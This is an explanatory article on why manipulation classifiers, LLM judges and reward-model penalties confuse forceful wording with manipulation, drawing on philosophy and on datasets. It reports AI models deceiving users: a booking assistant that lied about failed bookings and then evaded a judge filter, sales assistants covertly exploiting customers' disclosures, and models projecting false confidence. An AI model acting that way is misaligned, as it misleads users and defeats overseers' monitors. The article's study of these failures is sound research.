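# Emotional, vivid and confident language as confounds in learned manipulation classifiers

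## What is a manipulation classifier, and how can wording mislead it?

A manipulation classifier is a machine-learning system that predicts whether a piece of text manipulates the person it addresses. Manipulation here means influence that works by circumventing or degrading a person's reasoning, though philosophers and researchers dispute the definition. Rational persuasion, by contrast, works by giving relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine. Both definitions are close to those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro for manipulative behaviour.

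Whether a message is manipulative depends largely on whether its facts are true, whether its reasons bear on the decision, and what its writer left out. A classifier's input is only the text and perhaps some of the surrounding conversation. Manipulative text often sounds emotional, certain, urgent or vivid, but so does much honest text. A classifier that relies on these qualities will therefore flag some honest messages and miss some manipulative ones that are plainly worded.

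### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest classifier takes one message and returns yes or no. Many classifiers first compute a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and flag the text if the score is above a threshold the developer chose. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but also flags more innocent messages. Other classifiers return several labels at once. *Hidden Persuasion* (2025) describes a version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, that lists the manipulation techniques in a social media post.

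The same message can exploit one person and leave another unharmed, so it matters a great deal what a classifier sees besides the message. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined customer-service assistants whose operators had secretly told them to promote one of two options. The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used something the customer had disclosed, such as anxiety or lack of money, as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. In one test, they replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, kept the reply the same, and had two language models label each reply again. The label flipped for 4,226 replies. On these, a classifier that saw only the reply could do no better than chance, while one that also saw the customer's message reached 96.1% accuracy.

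### Fine-tuned classifiers, LLM judges and reward models

Manipulation classifiers come in three main forms. One is the fine-tuned classifier. Developers start with a model that has already learned general patterns of language, show it labeled texts, and adjust its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The model learns whatever patterns in the examples predict the label, without a written rule for manipulation. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two compact text models to tell exploitative sales pushes from ordinary ones. On test sets with equal numbers of each, where guessing gives 50%, the better model averaged 79.3% accuracy when given only the reply and 83.0% when also given the customer's message. A much cruder method, which uses only how often words and word pairs occur, reached 63.7%.

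Fine-tuned classifiers suit content moderation, where there is a lot of text and each decision must take little computation. Perspective API (*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*), an established service for a related task, scores comments for rudeness and disrespect so that moderators can review them more easily. It does not score manipulation, but a manipulation classifier could be used in the same way.

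An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or label text. The prompt typically contains a definition and sometimes a few worked examples, and the model needs no further training. *Must Read*, a survey of computational persuasion (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), lists moderation, feedback and safety monitoring among the possible uses. Developers already use LLM judges to evaluate models before release. Akbulut and colleagues prompted a judge to look for eight cues, among them appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. The judge detected at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers told Gemini to use the cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation by its models.

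How much to trust such percentages depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge used by Akbulut and colleagues was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against human labels fell to 57.3%. The human labels for that set are not very reliable, since experts and laypeople agreed no more than chance would predict on a small sample. Judges given only a question, with no examples, did poorly in tests by Jiang and colleagues, where the best averaged about 62%.

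A reward model is a model that scores answers, usually learned from human preferences, and whose score another model is trained to raise. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. In the usual formulation, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, also use, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b for prompt x is

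P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

A developer who wants less manipulation can subtract a term from this score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · m(x, y).

Here m is a manipulation classifier's score for answer y, and the weight λ sets how much that score counts. The subtracted term is a manipulation penalty. Suppose λ is 2. An answer that people like (r = 3.0) but that the classifier rates as highly manipulative (m = 0.9) gets a total of 1.2. A duller answer with r = 2.0 and m = 0.1 scores higher, at 1.8. Training then makes answers like the second more probable, and the effect on the model's prose depends on which features of an answer raise m.

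Baldo and colleagues trained models with this kind of reward, although their penalties targeted other habits, such as filler openings in counselling replies. An LLM judge checked each answer against a list of unwanted behaviours, and each match lowered the reward by half a point. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar method used on a commercial model. The company scored answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and used the score as a reward signal in training.

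### Counting the mistakes

Three figures describe a classifier's errors, and a small example shows how they differ. In a set of 100 messages, 10 are manipulative. A classifier flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, for a total of 17.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are manipulative: 8 of 17, or 47%.
- Recall is the share of manipulative texts that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
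- The false-positive rate is the share of non-manipulative texts that the classifier flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.

More than half of this classifier's flags are wrong, even though its false-positive rate is only 10%, because honest messages outnumber manipulative ones nine to one. Accuracy is little help here, since the classifier labels 89 of the 100 messages correctly, and one that never flagged anything would label 90 correctly. The proportions are realistic, as 9.1% of the replies in one of Jiang and colleagues' test sets were exploitative.

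### Four messages about a boiler

Forceful language means wording that uses emotion words ("frightening"), certainty markers ("clearly"), urgency ("now") or concrete imagery ("a family asleep in their beds"). Flat language uses none of these and often adds hedges, such as "may" or "it seems", which signal doubt.

A message can be forceful, manipulative, both or neither. The messages below are addressed to a household with a gas boiler. A faulty boiler can give off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas.

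| Message | Text | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forceful warning | Your carbon monoxide alarm clearly shows a dangerous reading. This is frightening: the gas can kill a family asleep in their beds. Get everyone out now, then call the gas emergency line. | The alarm does show a dangerous reading. |
| 2. Flat warning | Your carbon monoxide alarm seems to show a reading that may be dangerous. The gas can be fatal, including to people who are asleep. It would perhaps be sensible for everyone to leave the house at this point and then to call the gas emergency line. | The same. |
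| 3. Forceful sales pitch | Your boiler is clearly leaking carbon monoxide. This is frightening: the gas can kill a family asleep in their beds. Our offer ends at midnight, so order a new boiler now. | There is no leak, and the price will be the same tomorrow. |
| 4. Flat sales pitch | Our engineer found a worn valve in your boiler today. The boiler is fifteen years old. A new one might use somewhat less gas, and we could fit it next week. | A cheap new valve would cure the fault. The seller knows this and leaves it out. |

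The flat warning is a style rewrite of the forceful one, with different wording and tone but the same claims and reasons. A good classifier flags both sales pitches and neither warning. A classifier that responds to tone flags both forceful messages and neither flat one. Its precision, recall and false-positive rate on these four messages are all 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

The forceful warning and the forceful pitch share a whole sentence, and each contains one example of every kind of forceful language, so counting such phrases cannot distinguish them. Comparing their arguments can, at least partly. If carbon monoxide is filling the house, the family should leave at once, but ordering a new boiler does nothing to protect them tonight. The flat sales pitch is harder to classify because every sentence in it is true and it misleads by leaving out a possible repair. To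 detect that omission, a classifier needs the engineer's report or some knowledge of boilers.

An LLM judge can also go wrong by following its instructions exactly. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones, which covers the forceful pitch but not the forceful warning. Their looser definition of false urgency covers pressing someone to act by stressing a limited timeframe, even if the deadline is real, so "Get everyone out now" arguably meets it.

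As with boilers, honest and dishonest messages about smoking can both be forceful. Bozdag and colleagues reproduce sample anti-smoking messages from an earlier catalogue of persuasion techniques. The sample negative emotion appeal dwells on the pain of loved ones who watch the smoker fall ill and urges the smoker to quit before it is too late. The sample of false information warns that a single puff can instantly cause irreversible brain damage. Smoking does make people ill, but the claim about instant brain damage is made up.

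### Confounds and shortcuts

A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not what makes the label correct. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a confound and fails when the confound and the label no longer correlate. If 90 of 100 manipulative texts in a training set are forceful, but only 10 of 100 honest ones are, the rule "flag whatever is forceful" has 90% precision, 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. It would score about the same on a test set drawn from the same source, so that test would not reveal that the rule relies on a confound. On a collection of emergency notices, all honest and nearly all forceful, the rule would flag nearly every one.

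Jiang and colleagues tried to remove confounds before training by including as many positive as negative replies for every combination of scenario, customer situation, message type and model. A classifier that saw only the customer's message then scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing. The wording of the replies is harder to balance. To test its effect, the researchers measured how often a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing scores 50%. A classifier using only word counts scored 83% to 86% when the task was to find exploitative pushes among replies of every kind, many of which promoted nothing. Its score fell to between 67% and 70% when every reply was a push and only some exploited the customer, so much of its earlier success must have come from recognising sales talk.

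In another result from the same study, classifiers seem to have relied on a shortcut that failed when the assistants' instructions changed. The researchers trained the classifiers to tell whether a push came from an operator's hidden instruction, using replies from assistants with an openly worded sales goal. On similar replies from the same models, the classifiers scored 94.9% on this ranking measure. The score dropped to 61.2% when the assistants were told to hide the goal and write like a balanced adviser, and to 48.0% when they were told to give only plain facts. These replies still pushed the sales goal but lacked the signs that the classifiers had learned to detect.

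Some classifiers depend less on wording. In the same two conditions, those that looked for exploitation rather than its origin still scored 89.4% and 90.6%, and paraphrasing the replies lowered their scores by only 1.3 points. They did have trouble with sympathetic language. When the customer had disclosed a real vulnerability, they missed between 15.0% and 28.6% of the exploitative pushes by open-source models, compared with 8.1% to 15.8% when the customer had disclosed the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and pressuring sentences share most of their words because both mention the customer's trouble.

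A classifier that depends on tone flags sound messages that happen to be forceful. In moderation, this can hide the boiler warning from the people who need it. In an evaluation, it makes a model look more manipulative than it is. In training, it lowers the reward for answers whose urgency the facts justify.

A classifier that relies on emotional wording also lets calm manipulation pass, and a passing grade may reassure people who would otherwise have looked more closely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), for example, researchers trained a booking assistant on simulated user feedback, and it learned to lie that failed bookings had succeeded. When they added an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking at all, which the judge often failed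 to catch. Such discouragement differs from lying in substance as well as tone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the judge's failure was due to the milder wording.

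## When does emotional, urgent or confident wording make a message manipulative?

A feature is a pure confound only if it plays no part in making the label correct. The typeface of a scam letter is a pure confound because changing it would leave the scam the same. Forceful language, however, can be part of what makes a message manipulative. Calling a danger "deadly" is a claim about its severity, so the word helps deceive readers if the danger is trivial but not if the warning is accurate. On most philosophical accounts of manipulation, whether such wording is manipulative depends on how it compares with the facts.

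### Three accounts and an accurate warning

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys these accounts. It begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to drop a plan and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could make her feel guilty, heighten a fear she already has about the plan, or sulk until she gives in. Most definitions describe such tactics as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The forceful boiler warning is a good test case for all three because it is meant to frighten people who really are in danger.

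In the strictest sense, an influence bypasses reason if it changes behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. By this standard the boiler warning is not manipulation, because it gives the family something to deliberate about. But none of Irving's tactics is manipulation by this standard either, so the definition is too narrow. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This definition also excludes open warnings, but it excludes guilt trips and nagging too, which people call manipulation even though they are hard to miss.

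A broader version counts every non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. If emotions are non-rational, the boiler warning is manipulative, and so is showing graphic pictures of smoking's effects to smokers who already know the risks, or applying the Golden Rule by asking people to imagine how an act would feel from the other side. Few people would call any of these manipulative. A defender can reply that emotion is sometimes part of good reasoning, but then has to explain which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is what the definition was supposed to do. This broad version is the only one under which emotional wording alone could make a message manipulative.

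More recent accounts still define manipulation by its relation to reason, but they require that the influence make reasoning worse. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A frightening warning about a real gas leak is not manipulative on his account, because the fear tracks a good reason to leave the house.

The trickery account explains most clearly when an emotion is legitimate. In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states violate them. A belief violates its norm if it is false, attention if it is focused too much on something barely relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The boiler warning gives the family a true belief, directs their attention to the most important fact and frightens them about something frightening.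 The forceful sales pitch fails in all three respects, and so would a landlord's soothing message that the alarm is probably nothing, because calm can also be unsuitable.

Anne Barnhill's definition adds that the failing is typically, or in the context likely, not in the target's self-interest. The two definitions may differ on well-meant exaggeration. The claim that a single puff of a cigarette causes instant brain damage produces a false belief and excessive fear, so Noggle's definition covers it. It is less clear whether Barnhill's does, since a smoker who believes the claim may quit and be better off.

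Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whose standard applies. Suppose a boiler salesman misreads a meter and sincerely reports a leak that does not exist. In Noggle's 1996 account and a similar one by Claudia Mills, manipulation depends on whether the influencer regards the belief or emotion as faulty, so the salesman is mistaken but not manipulative. For Jason Hanna, it depends on whether the belief or emotion is actually faulty, so the pitch can count as manipulation. Under Noggle's and Mills's standard, two identical messages about identical boilers could deserve different labels because their senders believed different things.

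On the pressure account, manipulation lies between rational persuasion and coercion, and it works by attaching a bad consequence to refusal. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset the physician. The patient is intimidated and takes the drug without being convinced it is the best choice. The boiler warning also mentions a bad consequence, carbon monoxide poisoning, but the sender neither imposes nor controls it.

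Nearly every account therefore agrees that an accurate fear appeal is not manipulative. Michael Klenk's can be an exception, because he defines manipulation partly by the manipulator not caring whether the method reveals real reasons to the target. If a firm sends the frightening boiler message to every customer without checking any alarms, a few recipients will happen to have a leak. On Klenk's account, the firm manipulates even them, although everything it told them was true.

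### What emotive words contribute to an argument

Some theorists of argument hold that emotive words can convey reasons. Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, call a word emotive if it leads the listener to form a positive or negative judgment of the thing it refers to. They conclude that such words are often reasonable, and even necessary, in arguments about values.

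One of Macagno and Walton's examples is the sentence "Bob is a bloody criminal", which assumes that Bob did something, such as killing John, and that doing so is bad. The description is legitimate if the listener accepts both premises, but if the killing is in dispute, the emotive phrase hides the need to prove it. Aristotle described the same move in the *Rhetoric*, where an accuser's rage makes the defendant look guilty without showing that the defendant did anything. Macagno and Walton consider an emotive word fallacious when it stops the listener from asking critical questions or conceals that there are any to ask. Their test depends on the word's role in the exchange rather than the strength of the feeling.

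Removing an emotive word can also remove part of the claim. Macagno and Walton (2019) quote an old example, "You lied about it", which mainly means that the other person knew the opposite was true, but commonly expresses contempt as well. Changing it to "That was inaccurate" removes both the contempt and the accusation that the person knew. A style rewrite should keep that accusation, because otherwise a classifier that scores the two versions differently may be responding to a real difference in what they claim.

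Emotive vocabulary is only one way to stir emotion. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2014) contrasts Macagno and Walton's book *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, which deals with loaded words and definitions, with Walton's earlier work on appeals to pity and fear. A message can use loaded words without appealing to pity or fear, and the reverse. For example, "The last family to ignore this alarm did not wake up" is more frightening than most sentences with emotion words, though it contains none.

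### When each kind of forceful language is legitimate

Noggle's norms, with some extension, give a condition for each kind of forceful language.

An appeal to fear is legitimate if the danger is real and about as serious and likely as the message makes it seem. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, describe how a message can exaggerate a danger by repeating a minor one until it seems major or by treating isolated incidents as a trend. Similarly, an appeal to anger is legitimate only if someone has actually done wrong, and an appeal to guilt only if the person addressed is actually at fault.

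Urgency is legitimate if there is a real deadline and missing it would be as serious as the tone implies. A discount may end at midnight, but saving twenty pounds does not justify the tone of a gas leak warning. A false deadline does further harm by leaving the reader less time to check the message's other claims. In Macagno and Walton's terms, it interferes with critical questioning.

A certainty marker is legitimate if it matches the speaker's evidence. An engineer who has measured a leak can legitimately write "clearly", but one who is guessing cannot, even if the guess turns out to be right. The same condition applies to hedges. A cigarette company would mislead its customers by writing that smoking "may perhaps" harm some people. Of the two honest boiler warnings, the forceful one matches the evidence better, because the alarm does show a dangerous reading and the flat version has only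 "seems to". Language models can also break this condition, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback led models to project false confidence.

Concrete imagery is legitimate if it shows what typically happens in cases like the reader's. Suppose a medicine helps half the people who take it and seriously harms one in 100,000. A vivid account of one harmed patient may be accurate in every detail, but on its own it draws readers' attention to an outcome that almost none of them will experience. Stating how rare the harm is would largely fix this. A carbon monoxide warning that describes a family asleep in their beds needs no such correction, because the gas does kill people in their sleep.

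All four conditions compare the wording with the state of the world or the speaker's evidence, which limits what any classifier can learn from wording alone. Suppose shops send 1,000 identical messages that read "Our offer ends at midnight, so order now", and in 300 cases there is no deadline. A classifier that sees only the message must treat all 1,000 alike. It can either flag them all and be wrong about 700, or flag none and miss the 300 false deadlines. A record of each shop's prices would help distinguish these cases, but more training examples would not.

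Real messages, such as the forceful boiler pitch, usually contain more clues than this, but those clues come from the argument and its factual claims.

A classifier with no information about tone could not reliably detect exaggeration, because that requires comparing how much fear, urgency or confidence a message conveys with how much the facts support. Deleting every forceful word before classification would remove one of the two things being compared.

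### What researchers count as a manipulative cue

Developers have to turn ideas like these into definitions that a person or an LLM judge can apply. Two connected attempts come largely from Google DeepMind. El-Sayed and colleagues listed mechanisms by which language models might persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues consulted independent experts and then selected eight cues from that work for their LLM judge to detect. Only some of the definitions depend on whether the message is true.

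| Kind of wording | El-Sayed and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Fearmongering exaggerates or fabricates dangers. The broader heading, stimulating negative emotions, has no such condition. | The message must exaggerate a real danger or fabricate one. |
| Guilt | One way of stimulating negative emotions. The guilt may be deserved. | Making people feel that they have done wrong or caused harm, including by doing nothing. The guilt may be deserved. |
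| Urgency | No entry. | Pressing people to decide by stressing limited time or scarcity. The deadline may be real. |
| Certainty | Partly covered, where a model states false information with confidence. | No entry. |
| Concrete imagery | No entry. The nearest is cherry-picking of information. | No entry. |

The cues' names therefore don't reliably show what their definitions cover. A judge that applied the definitions literally would clear a frightening but accurate warning and flag a reminder that voter registration closes tonight.

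Guilt matters more in practice, because appeals to guilt were among the three most frequent cues that the judge found in Gemini's replies, along with appeals to fear and the disparagement of other groups. The replies came from conversations about public policy, and one of the American topics was whether people should have to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A main objection is that people would lose their insurance, and it is hard to tell a supporter this without suggesting that their choice would harm someone. The definition of an appeal to guilt doesn't depend on whether the harm is real, so some of the replies that the judge counted may have been fair argument. The researchers did not separate deserved guilt from undeserved, so the number of such replies is unknown.

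The cues about doubt have the same gap. One covers questioning the validity of information from other people or from institutions such as the news media. Read literally, it includes a correct fact-check of a newspaper story, though a judge may read the definitions more sensibly in practice. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cues are partly a matter of interpretation and "lack precise linguistic markers", which helps to explain why their judge did much worse on borderline replies than on clear ones.

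Such gaps would matter more if the definitions were used to train models. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and the alienation of other groups, and suggest using such classifiers as reward models.

Some definitions leave out truth for a reason, however. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output as exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They deliberately don't require misrepresentation, pointing out that taking advantage of someone's emotions need not create any false belief. They also accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. On their view, then, neither emotion nor accuracy alone determines whether a message is manipulative.

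### Emotional pressure that needs no falsehood

Guilt-tripping best supports the view that emotional pressure can be manipulative even when every claim is true. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend who gets you to come to the pub, although you cannot afford it, by implying that you would be a bad friend if you refused. On this view, the pressure can be manipulative even if you have cancelled four times and the friend is hurt.

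The trickery account can explain this case. Missing an evening for lack of money does not make anyone a bad friend, so the guilt is excessive even if the facts behind it are correct. But the account cannot explain every kind of pressure. If the friend says "Come, or I won't speak to you for a week" and means it, your belief about what will happen is true and your worry is proportionate. Most people would still call this manipulation, and only the pressure account explains why.

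Noggle's more recent theory, the Mistake Account (2025), is meant to cover both cases. On this account, pressure becomes manipulative when it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is a mistake in choosing even if no belief or emotion is faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether manipulative pressure works that way is still an open question.

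The pressure cases suggest a further condition for emotional language: the harm that the message emphasizes should come from the situation and not from the speaker's own reaction. "Your mother will be alone at Christmas" describes a consequence of staying away, while "I will never forgive you" adds one that the speaker would impose. A classifier can often detect this difference without checking any facts, so the text alone provides more evidence here than it does for fear or urgency. Emotional vocabulary is still an unreliable sign, because a calm message such as "If you stay at home, I shall draw my own conclusions" can put plenty of pressure on the reader. Nagging may not be detectable in any single message, since each request is harmless and the pressure comes from repetition.

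A message can also combine legitimate reasons with pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites scientifically proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. A single label for the whole message can't reflect both the good argument and the shaming. The effect also depends on the reader, since a warning that is proportionate to the danger may still cause excessive fear in someone prone to anxiety. If the sender knows this and relies on it, the case for calling the warning manipulative becomes much stronger, even though the words are the same.

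Ordinary people's judgements of manipulation vary as much as the theories do. Muir and colleagues collected ratings of 42 influence techniques from 164 people in the UK. Participants rated persuasive techniques as covert and fairly harmless, and manipulative or coercive ones as overt and harmful. The researchers had predicted that manipulative techniques would be seen as covert and persuasive ones as overt, in line with the idea that manipulation is hidden influence. Some techniques fitted both categories, and individuals differed considerably.

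The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that no definition will remove this disagreement. On Cohen's view, influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles clear examples of manipulation. Features such as exploiting a weakness or hiding one's methods vary in degree, and no sharp boundary separates manipulation from other influence. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels can give a score between 0 and 1, but that score usually reflects how likely a text is to be labelled "manipulative" rather than how manipulative it is. A mild guilt trip can score 0.5, and so can a message that could be either an honest warning or a complete fabrication.

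## How does forceful wording come to stand for manipulation in the training data?

Forceful wording can become associated with the label "manipulative" in a classifier's training data through the definitions of the labels, the choice of texts, or the judgement of the annotators who assign the labels.

### Labels for tone

Much of the data comes from research on propaganda. At first, researchers labelled whole articles by source, so everything an unreliable outlet published counted as propaganda. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, report that a model trained on such labels did well on outlets it had seen and much worse on new ones, which suggests it had learned to recognise the outlet. Other researchers instead labelled individual techniques, marking the exact words where each occurs.

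SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, ran such a task on news articles in 2020, with 14 techniques, and one on internet memes in 2021, with 22. The 2021 task defined loaded language as words with strong emotional implications, positive or negative, used to influence an audience. It defined an appeal to fear as building support for an idea by causing anxiety or panic about the alternative. Neither definition depends on whether the emotion fits the facts. Annotators found loaded language in the text of 489 of the 950 memes, usually in two or three words. They found a straw man, which misrepresents an opponent's position, in only 24.

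Later schemes kept these labels. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) annotated Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian social media posts for 25 persuasion techniques. Loaded language, which they group under "manipulative wording", was again the most frequent, with 1,110 of 7,412 marked passages. Their introduction describes emotional techniques as a way to secure agreement "when factual support is missing or weak", but their definition of loaded language omits that condition. Citing a valid authority is not a fallacy, according to the guidelines, yet it gets the same label as citing an invalid one. For attacks on someone's reputation, the truth of the claims is irrelevant under the guidelines to whether the technique works.

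Urgency also has a label, "appeal to time", which covers arguments that the moment to act has come. The English example is a line from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy." Training on this label does not teach a classifier to distinguish King's urgency from a salesman's invented deadline.

Persuasion techniques are not always manipulative, and these schemes do not define them as such. The problem arises when a developer treats any technique as a sign of manipulation, as the organisers of a 2025 competition on Ukrainian Telegram posts did. Of more than 9,500 posts, 68% counted as manipulative. According to *Hidden Persuasion*, which describes one of the leading entries, the competition defined manipulation as influence without clear factual support, but the entrants looked for manipulative narratives whether or not the claims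 had such support. The definition of an appeal to fear required a "misuse" of fear, so an accurate air-raid warning should not meet it. The definition of loaded language had no similar requirement, and that label applied to 2,959 of the 5,735 test posts.

Labels for tone are also easier to learn than labels for bad arguments. Piskorski and colleagues trained a crude classifier to identify the technique in each marked passage, using only runs of three to five characters as input. They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For loaded language, F1 was 0.60 in Bulgarian and 0.68 in Polish. For straw men, it was 0.06 and 0.00. Loaded language has more examples to learn from, but frequency doesn't fully explain the gap. In Bulgarian, the label for questioning someone's reputation was more frequent than loaded language,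 yet its F1 was only 0.26. Annotators also had trouble with flawed arguments, since spotting a straw man requires remembering what the opponent said earlier. The labels for such arguments are therefore likely to be less reliable as well as rarer.

*ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting disinformation, goes further and makes emotion manipulative by definition. Its instructions describe emotion as language "designed to bypass purely rational processing", which is close to the broad account on which every non-rational influence is manipulation. Its fear category covers language that makes readers feel threatened in order to provoke a protective reaction, often by emphasising immediate risks or serious health concerns. The forceful boiler warning fits this description. The word "designed" may not exempt an honest writer, because whoever assigns the label sees only the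 text.

In ExTax, four large language models assign the labels, and a formula softens those on which they disagree. If p is the share of models that find fear in a text, the label used for training is

y = p(1 − αH) + 0.5αH,

where H measures disagreement, from 0 when all four models agree to 1 when they split evenly, and α sets the strength of the correction. If α is 0.5, for instance, three votes out of four give a label of about 0.65 instead of 0.75. Four votes out of four always give 1. If all four models apply the definition of fear literally to the boiler warning, the formula leaves their shared mistake untouched, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot correct biases common to all the models.

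ExTax uses these labels as an intermediate step in predicting whether a text is disinformation. It learns that final task from labels in existing datasets. Although this could in principle teach it to give fear no weight, that is unlikely because fear, anger and manipulative wording were all more common in the disinformation than in the real news. In one test, the full system caught 81% of the disinformation and misclassified 12% of the real news, while a simpler baseline caught 60% and misclassified 7%. The two systems differ in several ways, so the emotion labels may not be responsible for the extra false alarms.

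A technique label also doesn't record whether the technique had any effect. Akbulut and colleagues compared the cues in Gemini's replies with changes in people's beliefs and found significant but mixed correlations.

### Filters for familiar phrases

Manipulation is rare in most conversation, so researchers who label randomly chosen dialogues will find little of it. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore filtered a large collection of dialogues from 617 film scripts before annotators saw any.

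For one filter, the researchers collected 175 key phrases from websites they found by searching for "phrases manipulative people use". The list includes "know your place" and "you would do it if you love me". A dialogue passed if one of its sentences contained all the words of a short phrase or at least 70% of the words of a long one. The filter selected 1,406 dialogues.

For the other filter, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to flag manipulative dialogues in the whole collection. They checked 1,378 of the flagged dialogues and found only 464 to be manipulative, a precision of 34%. They then used the checked dialogues to train BERT, a small language model, to tell manipulation from GPT-4's false alarms, and ran it on everything GPT-4 had flagged. This produced another 3,739 dialogues. After removing duplicates and poor examples, the researchers sent 4,876 dialogues to annotators,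 and 4,000 remained in the finished dataset. Every dialogue in the dataset either contains a familiar phrase or is one GPT-4 flagged.

An invented example shows the effect of this kind of filtering. A collection contains 1,000 manipulative dialogues and 9,000 honest ones. Half of the manipulative dialogues and a tenth of the honest ones use familiar phrasing. The filter passes 80% of the manipulative dialogues with familiar phrasing and 5% of those without it. It passes 40% of the honest dialogues with familiar phrasing and 1% of those without it.

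| Dialogues | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, familiar phrasing | 500 | 400 |
| Manipulative, plain phrasing | 500 | 25 |
| Honest, familiar phrasing | 900 | 360 |
| Honest, plain phrasing | 8,100 | 81 |

Filtering cuts the share of manipulative dialogues with plain phrasing from half to 6%, which leaves a classifier little chance to learn what plainly worded manipulation looks like. It also makes the honest dialogues harder to classify, because the share with familiar phrasing rises from 10% to 82%. This second change makes familiar phrasing less useful as a shortcut for detecting manipulation. Before filtering, it was five times as common in manipulative dialogues as in honest ones. Now that it appears in 94% of manipulative dialogues and 82% of honest ones, a classifier that flags every familiar phrase will often be wrong during training.

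Familiar phrasing is not always forceful. Wang and colleagues' list includes "I do not remember" and "it was not intentional", and *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?*, an article from the researchers' university, Dartmouth, gives "I know your manager". A classifier trained on such data may learn to recognise the clichés of manipulation more than emotional language.

Emotion probably does little to distinguish manipulative from non-manipulative dialogues within MentalManip. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to find the dominant emotion in each dialogue, and the distributions for the two classes were similar. Joy and anger were the most common emotions in both, so a rule that flags angry dialogues would work poorly. However, a single dominant emotion is a coarse description of a two-person dialogue that averages six or seven turns, and it omits the emotion's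 strength, as well as certainty, urgency and imagery. The distributions may also be similar partly because the filters selected honest dialogues that resembled manipulative ones. In ExTax's data, where the honest texts were ordinary news, fear and anger did differ between the classes.

The filters also make the dataset's best-known result harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo flagged as manipulative 312 (35%) of the 899 dialogues that all three annotators had judged non-manipulative, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 flagged 895 and 879. Wang and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake general toxicity, such as profanity, for manipulation. The larger Llama model still flagged nearly everything after training on existing datasets of toxic speech. Training it on MentalManip raised its accuracy to 77%, but flagging every test dialogue would have been 68% accurate, because 68% of them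 were manipulative. The published precision and recall imply that the model trained on MentalManip still flagged about 69 of the 184 non-manipulative test dialogues.

These false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday conversation, since many of the non-manipulative dialogues were in the dataset only because GPT-4 had already flagged them. The models are also several generations old. But a newer model trained on this dataset would learn from the same selection of examples, and later researchers have selected theirs in a similar way. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 to pick candidate dialogues from transcripts of *Survivor*, a reality show in which contestants scheme against each other.

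### What annotators respond to

Three students labelled each MentalManip dialogue. Wang and colleagues measured how well they agreed with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

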